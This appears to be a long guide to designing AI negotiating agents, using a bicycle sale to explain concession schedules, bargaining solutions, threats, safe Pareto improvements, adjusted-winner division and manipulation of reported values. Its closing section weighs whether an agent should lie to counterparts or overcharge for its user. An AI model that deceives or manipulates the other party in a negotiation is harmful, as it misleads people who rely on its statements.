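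Whether an agent should give way to stubborn opponents depends on what its designer wants. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a competition agent that makes large late concessions to opponents who also concede late, but none to hardliners, because a failed negotiation hurts a hardliner's tournament score more than the agent's. But a user selling something gains nothing from a stubborn buyer's loss, so her agent has a reason to refuse him only if the refusal will affect later offers, as with final offers.

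### Choosing the opening price

A higher opening price leaves more room to concede. Against the steady buyer, a steady agent that opens at $500 instead of $450 sells for about $357 instead of $350, a gain of only about $7. A buyer with other listings open may also take the higher opening price as a sign that the seller isn't serious.

Liang and Xu provide some evidence that a bold first offer helps. They paired the strongest models from three companies. Gemini-3-Pro claimed between 82% and 92% of the surplus in its first offer, equivalent to asking $382 to $392 for the bicycle. It ended up with 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, the best results of the three. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its costs and respond passively, and it kept only 27%. However, the models differ in many other ways, and the agents had nobody else to trade with, so an extreme first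 offer couldn't drive the other side to a competitor.

A sensible opening price is therefore close to the highest price the agent estimates a buyer might pay. This buyer will pay at most $400, so he won't accept an opening price of $450, but starting there doesn't rule out a later sale at $400.

### When to accept and where to stop

The standard rule is to accept any offer at least as good as the price the agent would ask next. Nguyen and colleagues used this rule for all their timetables. An agent that concedes steadily and has just asked $375 would ask $360 next, so it accepts $362. An agent that concedes late would ask $438 next, so it would refuse $362.

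Without such a rule, a language model can lose a good deal by continuing to bargain. In one of Deng and colleagues' transcripts, the seller could accept as little as $1,000 and the buyer could pay up to $1,100. The seller refused $1,050 and countered with $1,200, and the buyer left.

Towards the end, an agent also needs to recognise when an offer won't improve. Arnold's agent accepts a profitable offer once the other side stops improving it. This prevents some negotiations from failing, but a buyer who knows this rule can stop at $301 and wait. An offer that has stopped improving is effectively a final offer, so the agent should apply its policy for final offers.

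A buyer can exploit the timetable in the same way. If the price falls to the floor in round ten, he only has to wait until then to pay $300. The freight brokers' curve ended at a target price instead, and the true limit was only the walk-away point. For the bicycle, the curve could end at $350, for example, while the code check still enforces the $300 floor. Against the steady buyer, an agent that concedes steadily from $450 to $350 sells for about $370, which is $20 more than before.

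### Keeping old offers when the limit changes

Suppose the agent has just asked one buyer for $330 in round eight when another buyer makes a firm offer of $320. The floor rises to $320, and the steady formula now gives $333 for round nine. Raising the price looks like bad faith, which isn't worth an extra $3, so the agent should repeat $330 and then continue down the new curve. It should withdraw an offer only if that offer is now below the floor.

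Nguyen and colleagues prove that holding the old offer, or restarting the new curve at the point that matches it, prevents every such reversal. In their simulations, the target price changed once during each negotiation, and brokers with ordinary timetables went back on an offer 7 to 26 times per 100 negotiations. A language model that set prices freely went back on an offer 2.6 times per negotiation, though its instructions didn't forbid this. It closed about as many deals as the formula but saved less (64% against 69%). It was more flexible with stubborn opponents, reaching agreement with the most stubborn type in 33% of negotiations, against 4% for the formula.

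In another test, Nguyen and colleagues gave the stubborn role to a language model. It agreed 53% of the time, compared with 4% for a scripted program in the same role. This is another reason to let code choose the prices.

### Who should concede next

A timetable doesn't account for how much each side stands to lose. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule that does. Each side divides what it would lose by accepting the other's offer by what it would lose if the talks failed. The side with the smaller ratio concedes, because failure would be worse for it relative to accepting.

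Suppose the agent asks $380 and the buyer offers $330. The user would gain $80 at her price and $30 at his, so her ratio is (80 − 30)/80 = 0.63. The buyer would gain $70 at his price and $20 at hers, so his ratio is (70 − 20)/70 = 0.71. The user's ratio is smaller, so her agent should concede just enough to make the buyer's ratio the smaller one. At $369 the ratios are 0.565 for the user and 0.557 for the buyer, so the buyer should concede next. If both continue like this, they move towards each other in small steps and meet at $350.

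A shortcut for working out who concedes next is to multiply the two sides' gains at each proposed price. The side whose price has the smaller product concedes. The agent's $380 gives 80 × 20 = 1,600, and the buyer's $330 gives 30 × 70 = 2,100, so the agent concedes. Under this rule, the process ends at the price with the largest product.

To use the rule, the agent needs to know the buyer's ceiling, which it can't see. If it thinks the ceiling is $380 when it is really $400, it will concede more than it should. The rule is most useful when an intermediary knows both limits, or as a check on a timetable. An agent whose last few concessions have all been larger than the buyer's has probably conceded when it was the buyer's turn.

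### When both limits are private

In 1983, Chatterjee and Samuelson studied bargaining in which neither side knows the other's limit. In their model, the buyer and seller each submit one sealed price, and the halfway rule described earlier sets the price of any trade. Suppose the buyer's limit, v, and the seller's limit, c, are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The halfway rule rewards false reports, as shown earlier, and the model gives the best size for them. A small increase in the buyer's bid b has two effects. It wins him a few more trades, each worth v − b, and it raises the price he pays in all the trades he would have won anyway, by half the increase. If the seller's asks are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards, these effects balance when

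v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = (2/3)v + 1/12.

The same reasoning for the seller gives an ask of (2/3)c + 1/4, and such asks do start at 1/4, so the two plans fit together. Economists call this the linear equilibrium. The bid reaches the ask only if

v − c ≥ 1/4.

Suppose both limits could be anywhere from $250 to $450. The buyer's limit must then be at least $50 above the user's, a quarter of the $200 range, for them to trade. The user's limit is $300, and she asks $333. The buyer's limit is $400, and he bids $367, so the bicycle sells for $350. A buyer with a limit of $340 would bid only $327, so he and the user would miss a deal worth $40 to them together.

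Under this equilibrium, 44% of the worthwhile trades don't happen. These trades have the smallest gains, so the two sides still realise 84% of the possible gain. (The average possible gain is 1/6, and trades with a gap of at least 1/4 contribute 9/64, which is 84% of that.) The game has other equilibria. In one, both sides always name $350 and trade whenever that price suits them both.

Neither more rounds nor a cleverer procedure can ensure that every worthwhile deal goes through, because the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out a perfect intermediary, also covers haggling. It applies when the buyer's and seller's limits are independent, each can take any value in a range, and the ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure a deal is worthwhile. Some worthwhile deals must then fail if both sides join willingly, act in their own interest and get no outside money. For limits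 spread evenly over the same range, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can achieve more than 84% of the possible gains from trade on average.

Deng and colleagues' LLM agents did better than that, realising 92.7% of the possible gain without knowing each other's limits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes calculating bargainers. The agents had no information about the likely range of limits, and they sometimes accepted prices that gave them nothing or even broke their own limits. If designers make agents better at holding out for their own side, more of the small deals will probably fail.

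### Patience as a setting

The patience stated in an agent's instructions was the main influence on the split in Liang and Xu's experiments, but its effect was weaker than theory predicts. With d = 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, buyers should have received about 13% of the surplus but got 40%. With the numbers reversed, they should have received 91% but got 71%. In the bicycle example, the actual shares would give prices of $360 and $329, compared with predicted prices of $387 and $309. Going first hardly mattered, since buyers got 54% when they made the first offer and 53% when they didn't.

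Liang and Xu then asked what patience value a designer should give an agent when the user's real patience is known. They tried 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for one agent, kept the other agent's value at 0.9, and valued each result using the user's real patience.

| User's real d | Best setting for a selling agent | Best setting for a buying agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 for all nine models | 0.9 for four models, lower for five |
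| 0.7 | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

A selling agent can therefore start with 0.9 whichever of these applies to the user. The designer of a buying agent has to test the particular model. The gains from this tuning are probably smaller than they look, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results.

The agents also took about three rounds to agree, where theory predicts 1.25. At the stated levels of patience, the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. A user whose agent exchanges messages in seconds would lose almost no surplus to delay, but a firm that has a manager approve every counter-offer might lose a good deal.

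Models may not respond sensibly to a user's bargaining position when it is described in words. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in the sale of a house. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while the models' typical prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The researchers then varied the alternatives and time pressure of one or both sides. With a full description of the house, GPT-4o-mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six situations, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was strong. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only small ones. Their results are still a good reason to have code, rather than the model, turn a strong alternative into a higher limit and a slower concession.

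### Learning from refusals

An agent can also learn from each refusal, as some did in the Google DeepMind comparison by Qian and colleagues described earlier. Three players each received ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had private values for the other colours, so they could gain by swapping. Each player proposed three trades. The statistical agents, called Bayesian after the rule for updating probabilities, started with every value the other players might place on the chips and ruled out those that the players' answers contradicted. They then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

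Groups of these agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of chip colours. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 54% to 69%, and groups using Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, or proposed trades that would lose them money. They also traded away chips early when they could have got better trades for them later.

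The three types of player never played against each other, so the scores measure how well each type trades with its own kind. The Bayesian agents accepted any trade that gained them something, which benefited other Bayesian agents that asked for a lot. People refuse many such lopsided offers. The language models tested also date from 2024.

This method can go wrong in the earlier bicycle example, where the buyer's ceiling could be anywhere from $300 to $500 and the agent's best single offer was $400. If he refuses and the agent concludes that his ceiling is below $400, it will offer $350 next. A buyer who expects this will refuse $400 whatever his ceiling. Suppose he would pay up to $450 and each round of waiting reduces his gain by a tenth. He gains $50 by accepting $400, but the equivalent of $90 by waiting for $350.

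To make the buyer accept at once, the agent would have to plan a second offer of about $394 or more. A program can follow such a plan more reliably than a person who is tired of haggling. But the plan works only if the buyer knows about it. If he thinks the agent will soon drop to $350, he'll still wait.

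## Choosing a baseline and a rule for a fair division

The previous sections treated $350 as the fair price of the bicycle because it splits the $100 surplus evenly. That price depends on which outcome we measure each side's gain from and how we divide the gains. Two people who both want to be fair can choose differently on either point and arrive at prices tens of dollars apart.

### Adding the walk-away option or using it as a floor

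Suppose a woman and a man can share $100 if they agree on a split. She could leave and collect $60 elsewhere, and he has no alternative. One method gives her the $60 first and then splits the remaining $40 evenly, so she gets $80 and he gets $20. Another method starts from an even split and changes it only if somebody would do better by leaving. She would, so her share rises from $50 to $60 and he gets $40.

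| Value of her option | Option added before the split | Option used as a floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $50 and $50 | $50 and $50 |
| $30 | $65 and $35 | $50 and $50 |
| $60 | $80 and $20 | $60 and $40 |
| $90 | $95 and $5 | $90 and $10 |

Economists used to add the walk-away option to the baseline routinely. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called this practice naive. They predicted that an option makes no difference unless its owner would actually leave to take it, and in their experiment this prediction did well compared with the usual method.

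The reasoning is that a threat to leave works only if the person would get more by leaving. Somebody with a $30 option won't walk away from $50, so the other side needn't pay her extra for having that option. If the option is worth $60, the other side must match it but needn't pay more.

This argument assumes that the talks end only when somebody chooses to leave. If they can also collapse by accident, both sides may be left with their outside options, and it makes more sense to measure gains from those. Software agents lose almost nothing by exchanging a few more messages, but they do run out of rounds or lose the connection. The case for including outside options in the baseline is therefore stronger for them than for two people haggling in person.

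The choice also affects the price of the bicycle. To use the walk-away options only as floors, the agent needs to know what each side has while they are still bargaining. Suppose the bicycle is worth $200 to the user if it stays in her garage, and the buyer would pay up to $560 rather than have no bicycle. The midpoint is $380, and neither side would do better elsewhere, so that is the fair price by this method. If those values were $100 and $440, the midpoint would be $270, which is below the user's $300 floor, so the price would be $300.

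Few people could give such figures with any confidence, and nobody could check them. Prices elsewhere are easier to find and prove. That is a good practical reason to measure gains from $300 and $400, as this guide does, though it doesn't make $350 the only fair answer.

People often use neither method. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, work in pairs to divide 150 virtual hens. The hens laid eggs that the participants sold for real money. Each pair had five minutes, could chat freely and could see what both sides would earn.

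In one round, two people divided 150 hens. Without a deal, one would keep 90 and the other 30. If each person gets their walk-away amount plus half of the remaining 30 hens, they end up with 105 and 45. If the walk-away amounts serve only as minimums, the split is 90 and 60. An even split would give the stronger side 75 hens, which is worse than having no deal, yet 21% of the agreements in that round left someone worse off than no deal. The share was 52% in another round, where the stronger side's hens also laid twice as many eggs.

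Equal earnings were the most common agreement over all twelve rounds. But the floor method came closest to the agreements on average, because people rarely insisted on equality when it would have cost the stronger side 62% or more of what it could get by leaving.

A language model that imitates human bargaining might make the same sacrifice for its user, which is another reason for the code check on every commitment. Designers should also expect human counterparts with poor alternatives to resist unequal deals. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker side refused to earn less than its partner, even when the partner's first proposal would have left it better off than no deal.

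### When a threat sets the baseline

So far the baseline has been something that would happen anyway, but a side can also try to change it. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to bargainers who first announce what they will do if the talks fail and then share the gains over that outcome. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, explain how this works using the example of two hot-dog vendors.

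Each vendor can go to the airport, which has 80 customers, or to the beach, which has 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor 1 at the airport | $120 and $40 | $240 and $200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | $600 and $80 | $300 and $100 |

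Without a deal, both vendors go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $300 and vendor 2 earns $100. If vendor 2 went to the airport instead, vendor 1 would earn $600 and vendor 2 would earn $80, for a total of $680, which is $280 more. Splitting that gain equally gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240, so vendor 1 should pay vendor 2 $160 to leave the beach.

Kalai and Kalai call this result the *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive. The formula is

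vendor 1's value = (largest joint total)/2 + c,

and vendor 2's value is the same half minus c. The number c comes from a contest over half the difference between their earnings, which vendor 1 tries to raise and vendor 2 tries to lower. Both choose the beach, where half the difference is $100, so the values are 340 + 100 and 340 − 100.

Suppose vendor 2 now has a loudspeaker. Using it at the beach costs him $20 and drives away $100 of vendor 1's earnings whenever vendor 1 is there too. He would never use it for its own sake, but in the contest it lowers half the difference from $100 to $60. The coco value becomes $400 for vendor 1 and $280 for vendor 2, who gains $40 without ever using the loudspeaker.

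This follows from a principle behind the coco value, that giving a player an extra option should never lower that player's payoff. Kalai and Kalai defend the principle as natural for an arbiter who wants both sides to reveal all their options. The principle also rewards people for thinking up ways to do harm. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the same feature with more players, where each coalition maximises its own utility minus the opposing coalition's, and explores possible rules that give threats less weight.

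The bicycle buyer could make such a threat by saying he'll post a false review unless he gets a discount. The review would cost the user $40 in other business and cost him $10 in effort. Compared with no sale and a posted review, a sale without the review gains the two sides $150 in total, or $75 each. The user ends up $35 ahead of her walk-away option, and the price is $335. In general, the threat moves the price by half the difference between the harm to the person threatened and the cost to the person who carries it out, which here is $15.

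An agent that accepts this baseline pays $15 to every buyer who makes this threat. A designer can screen out such threats by asking whether the buyer would do the same thing if it couldn't affect the price. He would still buy from another seller, so that option belongs in the baseline. He wouldn't write the review, so the agent should calculate the fair price as though he had never mentioned it. Some buyers will then carry out their threats, and the designer has to weigh that loss against the number of threats that paying would attract.

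### When hardship sets the baseline

Hardship lowers the baseline even when nobody makes a threat. The user who needs rent money by Friday would accept $280, so an even split of the surplus sets the price at $340. If she faced eviction and would accept $200, an even split would set it at $300. Both sides would then gain $100 by this measure, but the buyer would pay $40 less than in the first case because the seller is desperate.

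The lower price is hard to call fair when the seller's difficulties have made the buyer richer, though one could argue that a quick sale is worth more to her. The agent can avoid this problem by measuring the fair split from $300, which an ordinary seller could get, and using $280 only to decide whether to accept a final offer. It then has no reason to mention the rent.

The same question arises when the user is selling and the buyer is poor. If the agent gives discounts for hardship, many buyers will claim hardship, and the agent can't check their claims. The agent should let the user decide whether to be generous.

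### Making failed threats less costly

A threat does the most damage when it fails and somebody carries it out. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for ways to reduce this damage without first settling who should win. A *Pareto improvement* makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to the agents' instructions *safe* if no principal is worse off than under the old instructions, however the agents would have played.

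In one example, two countries want the same desert, and each lets a commission decide whether to send the army to claim it or hold back.

| | Country B claims | Country B holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country A claims | −3 and −3 (war) | 2 and 0 |
| Country A holds back | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

The two governments then agree to leave their armies at home. Each commission can still claim the desert, but only by sending the country's leader. If both claim it, the result is a harmless argument instead of a war, and each country gets 1. However, both commissions must treat that clash as though it were still worth −3. Because they face the same numbers as before, they should make the same choices, so a country that would have won the desert still wins it. Each government's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one, since a country with an army could invade a country without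 one.

The same idea works for the two stubborn agents in the section on final offers. Each either insisted on $80 of the surplus or stayed flexible, and in 36% of cases both insisted and the bicycle went unsold. The two sides could agree to trade at $350 in those cases, while their agents keep choosing as though they would gain nothing if both insisted. Each side's average gain would rise from $32 to $50, and an agent that would have won $80 would still win it.

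The plan is vulnerable because the agents only pretend that a clash is costly. If the user secretly tells her agent that it isn't, the agent will always insist. Against a buyer's agent that still insists 60% of the time, she gains 0.4 × $80 + 0.6 × $50 = $62 on average, and the buyer gains $38. So each side needs a way to inspect the other's instructions. The plan also assumes that agents make the same choices in two games with the same structure, but language models may not, because a change of wording can change what they do.

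In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid the pretence by changing the real payoffs. In one example, a version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A crash is worth −9 to each. If the players can make binding promises about how to act and whom to pay, they can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. A crash is then worth −2 to each, the loser gets 3 instead of 1, and the winner still gets 5. Each player ranks the outcomes as before, so neither has a reason to play differently.

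Sauerberg and Oesterheld's other method, a contract with an outsider, can do this for the bicycle. Payments between the two sides can't, because every sale already shares out the full $100. Suppose an outsider pays the user and the buyer $18 each in advance. If both agents insist, the buyer still gets the bicycle, and the outsider collects the $100 gain. Every outcome, including this clash, is now $18 better for each side, so the agents' incentives stay the same. The outsider breaks even if clashes happen 36% of the time.

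The outsider would worry that the two sides might take the money and then secretly agree never to clash. Also, nobody would write such a contract for one bicycle, though firms might for large deals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games and found that payments in particular made safe improvements much more common. This is evidence about how often such agreements exist, but working agents may still fail to use them.

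*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a related construction called renegotiation. Each program first works out what its ordinary strategy would lead to, and the programs move to a better outcome only if that result would be wasteful. A simpler rule, such as "if the talks fail, sell at $350", would change the bargaining, because a seller's agent that expects at least $350 after a failure has no reason to accept less.

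### Three rules for dividing the gains

Once the two sides agree on a baseline, they need a rule. Write x and y for their gains over the baseline.

- The *Nash solution* is the feasible outcome with the largest product x × y.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the best outcome at which x and y are in the same ratio as the most that each side could have gained.
- The *equal-gain solution*, which theorists call egalitarian, is the best outcome at which x = y.

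Theorists judge these rules by their *axioms*, general requirements that seem reasonable before looking at any particular case. All three rules leave nobody below the baseline and are symmetric, meaning that two sides in identical positions get the same. They differ on the following requirements.

| Requirement | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No possible gain goes to waste | Yes | Yes | Not always |
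| Changing the units of one side's payoffs doesn't change the deal (*scale invariance*) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Removing options that nobody chose doesn't change the deal (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Better options for one side never reduce its payoff (*monotonicity*) | No | Yes | Yes |

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets symmetry, the baseline condition and the requirements marked "yes" in its column. Kalai and Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that replacing independence with monotonicity leads to their rule instead.

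In the bicycle example, every rule gives each side $50, for a price of $350, because the gains always add up to $100 and either side could in principle gain all of it. This assumes that the agent counts gains in dollars. The answer can change if the agent uses a measure that allows for the user's dislike of risk. Suppose her satisfaction grows with the square root of her gain, while the buyer's grows in proportion to the dollars gained. The Nash solution then gives her a third of the surplus, for a price of $333. She gets about $17 less because she dislikes risk, which is a good reason for the agent to count gains in dollars.

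The rules no longer all give the same division when something limits one side's gain. Suppose the website caps the price of second-hand bicycles at $360. The user can now gain at most $60, while the buyer could still gain $100. The Nash solution remains $50 each, because $50 × $50 is the largest product available, and the equal-gain solution is also $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets the gains in the ratio 60 to 100, which gives the user $37.50, the buyer $62.50 and a price of $337.50.

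Both answers are defensible. The user's agent can argue that the cap shouldn't affect the deal, because it only rules out prices above $360, which nobody was going to choose. The buyer's agent can reply that the user's prospects are now worse and that a fair share should reflect that. If the cap were $330, the equal-gain rule, applied strictly, would give each side $30 and waste the remaining $40. In practice, the agents should let the buyer have that $40, since it costs the user nothing.

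The Nash solution can leave one side worse off even when a new option improves what that side could get. Suppose two firms are choosing a joint project and can't pay each other. Three plans would give them gains of 0 and 100, 75 and 75, or 100 and 0, and they can also mix plans. All three rules pick 75 and 75. Then somebody finds a new plan worth 100 to the first firm and 70 to the second. Whatever the first firm gets, the second can now do at least as well as before. The Nash solution moves to the new plan because 100 × 70 is larger than 75 × 75, so the second firm loses 5. The other two rules would mix plans so that each firm gained about 77. Under the Nash rule, the second firm's agent therefore has a reason not to disclose the new plan.

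People object to the consequences of scale invariance. In one of Navarro and Veszteg's rounds, each person would keep 30 hens if they made no deal, but one person's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's.

| Rule | Hens (ordinary, productive) | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky | 75 and 75 | 75 and 150 |
| Equal gain | 90 and 60 | 90 and 120 |
| Equal earnings | 100 and 50 | 100 and 100 |

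The first two rules ignore how many eggs a hen lays, but participants tended to give more hens to the person whose hens laid fewer. Navarro and Veszteg conclude that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions describe people's agreements poorly. The participants could see each other's earnings, which made equal money an obvious target. Buyers and sellers can't aim for that when each side's gain is private. An agent that explains its price to a person should still expect "we both gain $50" to be better received than an argument about the product of the two gains.

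### When fair-minded agents disagree

With the $360 cap, an agent built on the Nash solution insists on $350, and one built on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution insists on $337.50. Neither demand is greedy, and both follow rules with decades of theory behind them. If neither agent concedes, their users lose a $100 surplus because of a $12.50 difference in price.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure with small trained programs. In one game, the two players must pick the same option or get nothing. The first option gives one player 4 and the other 1, and the second gives each player 2.

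| Standard | Choice | Average payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest total | First option | 4 and 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Second option | 2 and 2 |
| Largest product (Nash) | Toss a coin | 3 and 1.5 |

Stastny and colleagues trained the programs separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious form of cooperation, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs usually cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the lopsided games, they did slightly worse when both followed the same standard and much worse when they followed different ones. In a more complex game, some programs treated a partner's different standard as cheating and punished it.

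People have similar trouble. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2021) gave bargainers more information about each other's values and costs. This helped them agree when there was little to gain, but it didn't raise efficiency overall, because when there was a lot to gain, people took more risks and their ideas of fairness clashed.

Stastny and colleagues address this by giving each program a set of acceptable standards. When a program notices that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that doesn't fit any standard in the set. In tests on the game above, the two programs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

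For the bicycle, the user's agent could aim for $350 but accept any price down to $337.50. Refusing $337.50 would lose her $37.50. The agent should compare an offer with this minimum before it applies graded refusal, the policy of accepting low offers only some of the time, so that it doesn't treat an honest difference over what is fair as an attempt to exploit it.

Stastny and colleagues point out that a program willing to follow either of two standards will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. A buyer's agent that accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky would get a price of $337.50 from the flexible agent every time. Splitting the difference at $343.75 doesn't solve this, because it rewards the buyer for adopting a more extreme standard.

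A few restrictions keep the loss small. The agent should accept only impartial standards, which give the same answer if the two sides swap places. This rules out "buyers deserve 80%". The list of accepted standards should also be short, so that a stubborn counterpart can gain only the difference between two respectable answers. When the same firms trade often, their agents can agree on a standard before they know whom it will favour. An agent with a memory can also check for consistency. A buyer's agent that relied on Kalai-Smorodinsky when the seller faced a cap should accept the same rule when the buyer faces one.

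These programs were simple, and Stastny and colleagues assumed that each knew the other's payoffs. Agents that haggle in language usually don't, so they have more trouble telling an offer based on an unfamiliar standard of fairness from one that is merely low. But they can ask the other side to explain its offer. If a buyer's agent can name the rule behind its $337.50, the seller can check whether the rule gives that price.

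### Dividing several goods

Some negotiations are about who gets what. Suppose the user and a partner are closing a bicycle repair business, and their agents must divide a van, a set of tools and a stock of spare parts. Each owner spreads 100 points over the items.

| Item | User's points | Partner's points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Van | 50 | 40 |
| Tools | 30 | 20 |
| Spare parts | 20 | 40 |

A division is *envy-free* if neither side would rather have the other's share. It is *equitable* if both sides give their own shares the same number of points. Cutting everything in half meets both conditions and leaves each owner with 50 points, but is inefficient because the partner would trade some of the tools for more of the parts.

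The *adjusted-winner procedure*, invented by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, does better. It works as follows:

1. Give each item to the side that gave it more points. The user gets the van and the tools, worth 80 points to her. The partner gets the parts, worth 40 points to him.
2. Take the items of the side that is ahead and divide her points for each by his. The van's ratio is 50/40 = 1.25 and the tools' ratio is 30/20 = 1.5.
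3. Transfer the item with the lowest ratio, bit by bit, until the totals are equal. If she gives up a fraction t of the van, then 80 − 50t = 40 + 40t, so t = 4/9.

The user keeps the tools and five-ninths of the van, and the partner gets the parts and four-ninths of the van. Each values their own share at 57.8 points and the other's at 42.2, so neither envies the other. The van is the first item to move from the user to the partner because the user loses the fewest points on it for each point the partner gains.

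Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, prove that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that is always efficient and equitable while splitting at most one item. They report that people have used it for divorce settlements, and they mention research finding that the agreement between Israel and Egypt under President Carter was close to what the procedure would have produced.

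The owners can't physically divide the van, but they could use it in alternate weeks or sell it and share the money. If they insist on keeping every item whole, the user could take the van and the partner the rest, which gives them 50 and 60 points respectively. Neither would envy the other, though the result isn't equitable. If they can also exchange money, and a point is worth $100 to each of them, a better solution is for the user to keep the van and the tools and pay her partner $2,000, which leaves each of them with the equivalent of 60 points.

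That last step needs care because a point may be worth different amounts to the two sides. A hundred points might stand for $10,000 to the user and $4,000 to her partner, but the procedure counts them equally, just as the Nash solution ignores the scale of each side's utilities. The procedure also ignores walk-away options, so each agent should compare its principal's share with what the principal could get by refusing.

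The agents should make offers on whole packages. Bochet and colleagues found that, to reach agreement, bargainers needed to be able to name a price for a combination of issues instead of settling them separately. An agent that settles the van first and the tools second may use up its concessions before it learns that the partner mainly wants the parts.

### How false reports distort each rule

Every method in this section divides the gains that the two sides report, and each rewards a different lie.

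| Method | Lie that pays | Effect when $100 is at stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option added before the split | Overstate the option | Claiming $40 instead of $30 raises the share from $65 to $70 |
| Option used as a floor | Claim an option worth more than half | Claiming $40 changes nothing, but claiming $70 raises the share from $50 to $70 |
| Nash | Hide a dislike of risk | The cautious user gets $50 instead of $33 |
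| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Hide a limit on one's own gain | A side that can gain at most $60 gets $50 instead of $37.50 |
| Equal gain | Understate the value of every gain | Claiming that each dollar is worth only 50 cents raises the share from $50 to $67 |

An overstated walk-away option also distorts the last three rules whenever they use that option as the baseline, just as a false limit distorts the halfway rule for sealed bids. The floor method resists small exaggerations but rewards large ones dollar for dollar.

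The agent can check some of these claims, for example by asking for a link to the other seller's listing or looking up the website's price cap. It can't verify that somebody dislikes risk or values each dollar at 50 cents, so it should leave such claims out of the calculation.

Rewarding honesty may not be enough to make a human counterpart bid honestly. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) paid people a bonus for reaching a settlement. When the bonus was large enough, bidding honestly was the best strategy whatever the other side did, but people still shaded their bids in their own favor.

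Adjusted winner is also open to manipulation. Suppose the user knows that her partner will report 40, 20 and 40. She can report 41, 21 and 38, which puts her one point above him on both the van and the tools. By these reports she is only 22 points ahead, so the procedure takes about 27% of the van from her instead of 44%. By her true values she ends up with 66.4 points, while he gets 50.9.

If he has the same idea and expects her to report honestly, he might report 49, 29 and 22. If both misreport, the procedure gives him the tools and five-ninths of the van, and her the parts and the rest of the van. By their true values, each gets 42.2 points. Neither wanted the share they received, and both would have done better by splitting every item in half.

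An honest report is much safer. Aziz and colleagues show that it guarantees a user at least half of the total by her own values, whatever the other side reports. To do much better than that, a user needs accurate information about the other side's points, so an agent should keep its user's values private until both sides have submitted theirs.

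## Whether the agent should bargain fairly or for the highest payoff

The designer has to decide whether the agent should lie or demand more than a fair price when doing so would get the user more. By reporting honestly to the adjusted-winner procedure, the user got 58 points, and she would have got 66 with a well-informed lie. Her agent could tell that lie for her, just as it could hold out for $380 from a bicycle buyer when the fair price is $350.

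### The case for the highest payoff

The user chose the agent to act for her, and the buyer can find an agent of his own. If her agent could get $380 and settles for $350, the designer has given $30 of her money to a stranger. People expect human representatives not to do this. An American stockbroker, for example, must look for the best available price. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* says that Anthropic's researchers make this comparison in their report on Project Swap.

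Some users want to be generous. One employee in Anthropic's Project Deal said his colleagues should think of him as "nice and not a haggler", and a loyal agent should follow that wish. But a user who has said nothing about generosity hasn't agreed to pay for it. She may also be poorer than the buyer, in which case an even split isn't obviously fair to her.

A fair agent is also easy to exploit. If it sets a price that splits the gains from the trade equally, a buyer can lower that price by understating the most he would pay. A payoff-maximising agent doesn't have to give him half the gains, so the lie matters only if it changes the agent's estimate of what he will pay.

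Defenders of bargaining for the highest payoff can also argue that the buyer doesn't need the seller's agent to look after him. A lawyer argues for only one side, and the result is often reasonable because both sides have a lawyer. Whether this works for software depends on how evenly matched the agents are.

### The case for a fair split

An agent that asks for less closes more deals, and buyers come back to a seller who treated them well. Both effects raise the user's own gain, so even a payoff-maximising agent has good reason to ask for $350 instead of $390. They support a fairness-based policy only if the agent can't estimate them, which is often the case. A designer can measure the average sale price in an afternoon, but it may take a year to notice that customers have stopped coming back. An agent tuned on sale prices alone will therefore ask for too much, and a rule of fairness can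 correct some of the error.

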